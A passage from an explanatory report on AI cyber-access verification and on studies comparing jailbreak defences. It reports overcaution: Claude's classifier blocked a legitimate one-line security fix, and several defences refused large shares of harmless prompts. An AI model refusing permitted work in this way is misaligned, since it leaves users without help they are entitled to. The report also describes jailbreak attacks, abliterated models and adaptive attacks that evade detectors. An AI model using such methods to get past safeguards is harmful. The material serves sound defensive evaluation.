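Unlike the June export order, the verification programme doesn't bar foreign nationals, and the Glasswing expansion covered about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Location can still count against an applicant. In an October version of the terms, Anthropic said it considers the legal environment an organisation works in, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more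 cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a foreign power company may wonder how much it would have to disclose to Washington.

### Privacy, impersonation and delay

The French trade magazine LeMagIT describes the programme as a bargain in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters (*Cybersécurité et IA*, 2026). Individual applicants must provide a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the images are held by Persona, which also checks ages for OpenAI, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Identity checks had already worried some users in April, when Anthropic began requiring them for certain functions, according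 to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*.

Members normally also have to let Anthropic retain their data. For Mythos-class models, the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. This is a much more serious demand for a security team than for someone who wants help with a letter, because the team's prompts can contain its employer's source code and a list of unpatched security flaws.

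Anthropic retains data because checking a person once doesn't prove who is using the account later. Thieves have misused AI models with credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that a developer can hardly detect this without monitoring traffic. Verified accounts are especially attractive targets because their safeguards are looser. Members must therefore use multi-factor authentication, and any access keys for software must expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer allows these keys.

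Privacy therefore conflicts with protection against impersonation. Anthropic's proposed solution is to keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls while still checking it for misuse. Anthropic announced this system in September, but it still wasn't generally available by early December. In the meantime, some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without data retention, but individuals can't.

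In July, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* gave a target waiting time of two business days. The target rose to seven when the new tiers opened in October, and has since returned to two days for Defense Access. Reviews for the Red Team tier take more than two weeks because of high demand, though applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

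A two-day wait for access is short for a company planning next month's tests, but far too long for a team that discovers the block while an attacker is inside its network. To have access in time, that team would need to know in advance that the public model will block its requests, and apply before an attack.

### A developer's complaint

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a post on the blog ./techtipsy, describes why its author, a senior product engineer, decided that verification wasn't worth it. The engineer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line repair, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer looked up the verification programme and objected to the wait, the identity check, the data retention and the chance of being turned down anyway.

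Anthropic tells users that they can repair known flaws with its public models, so the classifier blocked the engineer by mistake. The engineer shouldn't have needed the programme. Verification is a poor remedy for such errors because it makes harmless users do the work of correcting them.

The engineer's second complaint fits the programme better. When a new exploit becomes public, they want to adapt the published code and test whether it works against their own services, as an attacker would. Defense Access covers this kind of testing, but only for people who accept its conditions.

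### Where refused users go

The engineer switched to open-weight models hosted in the European Union, such as GLM 5.3, which anyone can download and run. The engineer reported using them to prove that the flaw was real, help repair it, and confirm that the repair worked. Anthropic lost the request and any chance to monitor or restrict what the user did next. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't patch their copies the way it can patch a model it hosts.

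This is one angry account, but it gives the order of events, which general adoption figures don't. The engineer tried Claude, hit a block, and then used another model for the same task. A rise in the use of open-weight models wouldn't by itself show that refusals caused it, because companies also choose these models when they are cheaper, can be adapted, or keep data on servers the company trusts. Even this engineer mentioned that the replacement ran in the EU, so the block may not have been the only reason for choosing it. Joseph Perla's customers also had reasons besides Claude's safeguards for wanting to rely on it less.

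A developer could measure the effect by comparing accounts that hit a block with similar accounts that didn't. Suppose 10% of the blocked accounts stop using the tool within a month, and 8% of the others do. Refusals would then explain about two of those ten percentage points. The comparison would miss people who keep paying for Claude but send their security questions elsewhere, as the engineer may have done.

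The engineer also argues that safeguards don't hinder criminals, who can use "abliterated" open-weight models, which are altered to remove their refusals. The argument is strong for simple tasks. If a freely available model can find and exploit a flaw, Claude's refusal prevents little harm and mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

It is weaker for difficult tasks. The thefts of customers' credentials suggest that some attackers still think access to restricted models is worth stealing, although a thief may only want free computing or someone else's name on the account. As long as the best closed models can do things that open-weight models can't, blocking those things denies attackers something. But a harmless user who leaves for an open-weight model also gets worse help with those tasks, although the engineer, who needed only a one-line repair, lost nothing by leaving.

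## Laboratory comparisons of jailbreak defences

Researchers can measure how much a safeguard reduces a model's usefulness by adding one defence at a time to an unchanged model and asking the same questions with and without it. Most product cases don't allow this comparison, because developers often change the model or the rules at the same time. Mercor made a similar comparison for Fable 5, but only for one patch.

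### Eleven defences on the same models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* compares 11 defences on six small open models. The researchers counted how often each model answered unsafe questions from XSTest and how often it refused harmless ones from XSTest and Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary chatbot queries. They also tested the models on mathematics, law, health and instruction-following, and recorded the time and tokens each defence used.

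A rule-based defence, such as a perplexity filter, blocks prompts that fail a fixed test. A self-reflective defence makes the model examine the request or its own draft answer before replying. A multi-round defence compares the model's answers to several altered copies of the prompt. The researchers found that rule-based defences preserved task scores best, self-reflective ones often raised over-refusal, and multi-round ones took the most time.

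Self-Defend, a self-reflective defence, stopped the largest number of unsafe answers, but its side effects depended heavily on the model. With it, Mistral 7B answered 1% of the unsafe questions instead of 28%, but it also refused 68% of ordinary queries instead of 2%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 55% to 1%. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of the unsafe questions instead of 7.5%, refused 4.4% of ordinary queries instead of 1.6%, and kept its mathematics score of 81%. But its score on health questions fell from 53% to 14%, a loss that measuring only refusals and mathematics would have missed.

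SmoothLLM, a multi-round defence, stopped one more unsafe answer in 200, but it made Llama take six times as long to answer and cut its mathematics score from 81% to 55%. This test is unfair to SmoothLLM because the unsafe questions were plain ones without jailbreaks, and SmoothLLM changes a few characters to break jailbreaks that depend on exact wording.

On every model, the perplexity filter fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary queries, compared with under 3% without it, and it stopped almost no unsafe answers. These results don't support the paper's recommendation of such rules as the safest default for general-purpose chatbots. The filter left almost every task score unchanged, perhaps because the exam questions are carefully written, while users' messages are often short and untidy.

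The 43% could also be a mistake. A refusal is usually much shorter than an answer, so refusing that many queries should have reduced the average output length. Output was instead 8% to 10% longer with the filter, which makes sense only if the researchers left the refused queries out of that average. In *You Can’t Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, a 2025 web conference paper, Mai, Hong and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on seven models and found no change in accuracy, false refusals or successful jailbreaks. The two papers differ on how much the filter reduces a model's usefulness, but in both it stopped almost no jailbreaks.

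### Stopping every attack by refusing everything

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, running as agents with tools and a memory. Self-Reminder, a short instruction reminding the model to behave responsibly, gave the best overall result on Qwen. With it, the model stopped 99.0% of XSTest's harmful prompts and got the highest usefulness score, 81.6%, compared with 76.4% without a defence. The usefulness score averages an automatic grader's marks for relevance, quality and helpfulness.

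Qwen stopped 96.3% of these prompts without any defence, so the reminder added only 2.7 percentage points to reach 99.0%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.4% to 4.8% on Qwen and from 8% to 22% on Llama. In a separate test with nine kinds of jailbreak, the reminder cut the average attack success rate on Llama from 34% to 6.4%.

Two other defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, blocked every harmful XSTest prompt on both models, but they also blocked all 250 harmless ones, so their usefulness score was zero. Their overall accuracy was 44.4%, the share of harmful prompts in the test. A detector that flags everything may have been set up badly, so this result doesn't prove that either method must fail. Despite blocking every harmless XSTest prompt, Robust Aligned still let through 6.7% of attempts in the jailbreak test on Llama.

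When Mia and colleagues ranked defences by combined security, usefulness and efficiency, using no added defence came third on Qwen and second on Llama. But that ranking used plain harmful prompts, which the models mostly refused even without a defence, so it undervalues defences that help against jailbreaks.

The same defence can also do well in one laboratory and badly in another. Goal prioritisation tells a model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, it raised the share of unsafe questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 7.5% to 25.6%, and cut the model's mathematics score from 81% to 8%. Mia and colleagues found that it cut the same model's harmful answers from 2.5% to zero, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 8% to 17.6%. The two groups probably implemented it differently, which is a reason not to judge a method by a single test.

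### Stacking safeguards

Developers often combine safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards separately and together. They mainly used Vicuna 7B, an old open model that is easy to jailbreak, because a safeguard's effect is hard to measure if attacks rarely succeed. To measure false refusals, they used 100 harmless prompts, each written to match a harmful one.

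Without an added safeguard, Vicuna refused 8% of the harmless prompts. With one added, it refused between 8% and 39%, depending on the safeguard. The highest rate came from a system prompt that prepares the model to refuse. This safeguard did not reduce the success rate of the strongest attack, an automated search for persuasive prompts, which succeeded 75% of the time with it and 74% without it. It did help against weaker attacks. For example, prompts with a meaningless string attached succeeded 13% of the time with it and 32% without it.

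A guard model, a classifier about as large as Vicuna itself, was the only safeguard that greatly reduced the strongest attack's success rate, from 74% to 3%. It also raised the share of harmless prompts refused to 26%. Adding the other six safeguards raised that share to 83% but lowered the attack's success rate only to 2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The separate tests had not predicted such a high cost. If safeguard i refuses a share rᵢ of harmless prompts, and the refusals are independent, the share that a stack of seven refuses is

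1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r₇).

With the measured rates, this gives 81%. That should be an overestimate, because the formula counts Vicuna's own refusals seven times and because the safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards separately, only 60% of the prompts triggered at least one. The stack refused all of those prompts and 23 more that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The stack refused 398 of a sample of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

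Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair stopped more attacks than the stronger of its two safeguards did alone.

How much less useful the tool becomes also depends on how a developer combines the safeguards. In this stack, any one safeguard could block a prompt, whereas Anthropic's 2026 classifiers block an exchange only after a second check.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining a pair of detectors for diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it word by word. The models refused 12.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, both with no defence and with the first detector alone. Letting either detector refuse a prompt raised the rate to 20%. Applying a single threshold to a weighted average of their scores brought it down to 15.6%, reversing more than half of the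 increase, and slightly fewer attacks succeeded (3.3% instead of 3.7%).

### Low refusal rates on ordinary tasks

A developer who tests a safeguard only on ordinary questions could miss that it makes the model refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous. In the same study, Hazimeh and colleagues tested two simple defences on the model LLaDA 8B: a safety reminder and RPO, which adds specially optimised text to each prompt. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, refusals rose from 12.2% to 20.6% with the reminder and to 28.3% with RPO.

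A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would conclude that both defences were almost free.

Setting a classifier's threshold on ordinary prompts causes the same problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one detector to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. It then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts written to match harmful ones. It also blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts, but none of the prompts from the strongest attack, which was adapted to the detector.

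### Regular users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Mai and colleagues included two commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They used 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, about 3,000 jailbreak prompts, and 500 prompts that sound harmful but aren't clearly so. Half of those 500 came from a set labelled controversial, so some of the refusals the researchers counted as false are debatable.

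A safety reminder nearly tripled false refusals of sensitive questions on average across the seven models. The rate rose from 8% to 38% for GPT-3.5 and from 9% to 22% for GPT-4. The reminder also cut the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak against GPT-4 from about 34% to 11%. GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 77% to 82%, possibly because this and similar prompt changes made it write 34% more reasoning on average.

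Another defence puts examples of refusals into the prompt. It protected GPT-4 as well as the reminder did, but raised false refusals only from 9% to 13%. The same examples raised GPT-3.5's false refusals from 8% to 36%. On Llama 2, they cut accuracy from 31% to 3% and raised refusals from 46% to 91%. The researchers read Llama 2's replies and found that it often refused the harmful request in the example and ignored the user's question. The examples may cause fewer false refusals in a stronger model because it can tell an example from the question it has to answer, though one comparison between two OpenAI models can't establish this.

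### Defences that cost little

Some defences had only small drawbacks. In tests by Mia and colleagues, SafeProbing, which checks for signs of danger while the model writes, cut the average jailbreak success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 34% to 5.1%. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 8% to 6.4%, the usefulness score dropped by 1.4 points, and answers took 14% longer. On Qwen, however, refusals of harmless prompts tripled to 7.6% and the response time nearly doubled.

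*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger counter-example. Its method measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the text as it writes, and compares this with a baseline taken while the model read the prompt. If attention stays unusually spread out, the method weakens or reverses part of the model's internal computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of attacks stopped from 38% to 97% and reduced over-refusal from 5.6% to 1.4%. The model kept 94% of its normal speed, and a grader preferred its ordinary answers to the undefended model's about half the time.

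Comparing each prompt with its own baseline made the method selective. When Dang and colleagues removed that step, the defence still stopped 94% of attacks but refused 78% of the harmless test prompts. Two versions of the same defence can offer similar protection but refuse very different shares of harmless prompts.

The results were less favourable on some other models. Over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4% on Qwen3-14B, and Qwen3-8B gained less than two points of protection. The researchers were also testing their own defence, and they left testing it against attacks designed to defeat it for future work.

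### The results side by side

Each pair of figures gives the result without the defence and then with it. The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different attacks and different harmless prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* used plain unsafe questions instead of jailbreaks. A dash marks a measure without a comparable figure.

| Defence and model | Source | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests refused | Task or usefulness score | Running cost |
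|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Llama 3.1 8B | *When LLM Defenses Backfire* | 92.5% → 93% | 1.6% → 42.9% | 81% → 81% | 8% more time |
| Self-Defend, Mistral 7B | *When LLM Defenses Backfire* | 72% → 99% | 2% → 67.7% | 55% → 1% | 7% more time |
| SmoothLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | *When LLM Defenses Backfire* | 92.5% → 93% | 1.6% → 1.6% | 81% → 55% | 6 times the time |
| Safety reminder, Llama 3.1 8B | Mia and colleagues | 66% → 93.6% | 8% → 22% | 76% → 75.3% | 8% more time |
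| SafeProbing, Llama 3.1 8B | Mia and colleagues | 66% → 94.9% | 8% → 6.4% | 76% → 74.6% | 14% more time |
| Prompt Guard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mia and colleagues | 66% → 100% | 8% → 100% | 76% → 0% | 4% more time |
| Refusal-priming prompt, Vicuna 7B | Alotaibi and Ahmed | 26% → 25% | 8% → 39% | – | A longer prompt |
| Guard model, Vicuna 7B | Alotaibi and Ahmed | 26% → 97% | 8% → 26% | – | A second model of similar size |
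| All seven safeguards, Vicuna 7B | Alotaibi and Ahmed | 26% → 98% | 8% → 83% | – | A second model and several answers per prompt |
| Refusal examples, GPT-4 Turbo | Mai and colleagues | 66% → 89% | 9% → 13% | 77% → 82% | A longer prompt and longer answers |
| Two detectors combined, LLaDA 8B | Hazimeh and colleagues | 37% → 97% | 12.2% → 15.6% | – | One extra pass before answering |
| TERM, Llama 3.1 8B | Dang and colleagues | 38% → 97% | 5.6% → 1.4% | About equal | 6% slower |

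Defences that stop similar shares of attacks can differ widely in how they affect refusals of harmless requests. Five of the defences stopped between 97% and 99% of attacks, but the change in these refusals ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 75.

### Small models, fixed attacks and automatic graders

Most of these models are small and open, and commercial chatbots may behave differently. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from larger models. It turns each request into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline, and checks whether anything important has gone missing, which can be a sign of a disguised request. A second check examines the original prompt. On Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 29.3% to 10%, and of another from 15.2% to 0.1%. It wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary instructions and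 1.6% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. But a commercial model already has its own safeguards, so any new defence would be added to others that outsiders can't test separately.

Many of the tests also used fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adapt. The guard model tested by Alotaibi and Ahmed held the strongest attack to a 3% success rate, but a second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own requests, succeeded in 19% of attempts. That was barely below the 22% that succeeded without any safeguard, even though the second attacker made only a thirtieth as many attempts.

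Hazimeh and colleagues gave an attacker their detector's score after each attempt. After nine rounds of rewriting, the attacker had obtained a harmful answer for 11% of its goals, while the fixed version of the same attack had succeeded 0.6% of the time. Adapting the attack weakens the protection but doesn't change how the defence affects harmless prompts. Tests with fixed attacks therefore make the trade-off between protection and usefulness look better than it is.

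Counting only final answers can also overstate protection. When Mia and colleagues attacked an agent's planning stage, a defence that made the model check its own answer stopped every harmful final reply. But 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe, which matters if the agent can act on a plan before it replies.

Finally, most of the verdicts came from other language models. When the main grader used by Alotaibi and Ahmed judged identical text again, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. One of the researchers also judged 618 replies, mostly ones that were hard for the grader to classify, and counted 494 successful attacks where the automatic graders had counted 402. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 74% and 3%, but they could explain many of the small differences between defences.

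Automatic scoring of tasks has a similar weakness. Mai and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it wasn't in the requested format, so one version of Mistral 7B scored only 18%. Safety training raised its score to 50% because the retrained model followed the format better. That improvement would matter to someone whose software processes the answers, but much less to someone who reads them in a chat window.
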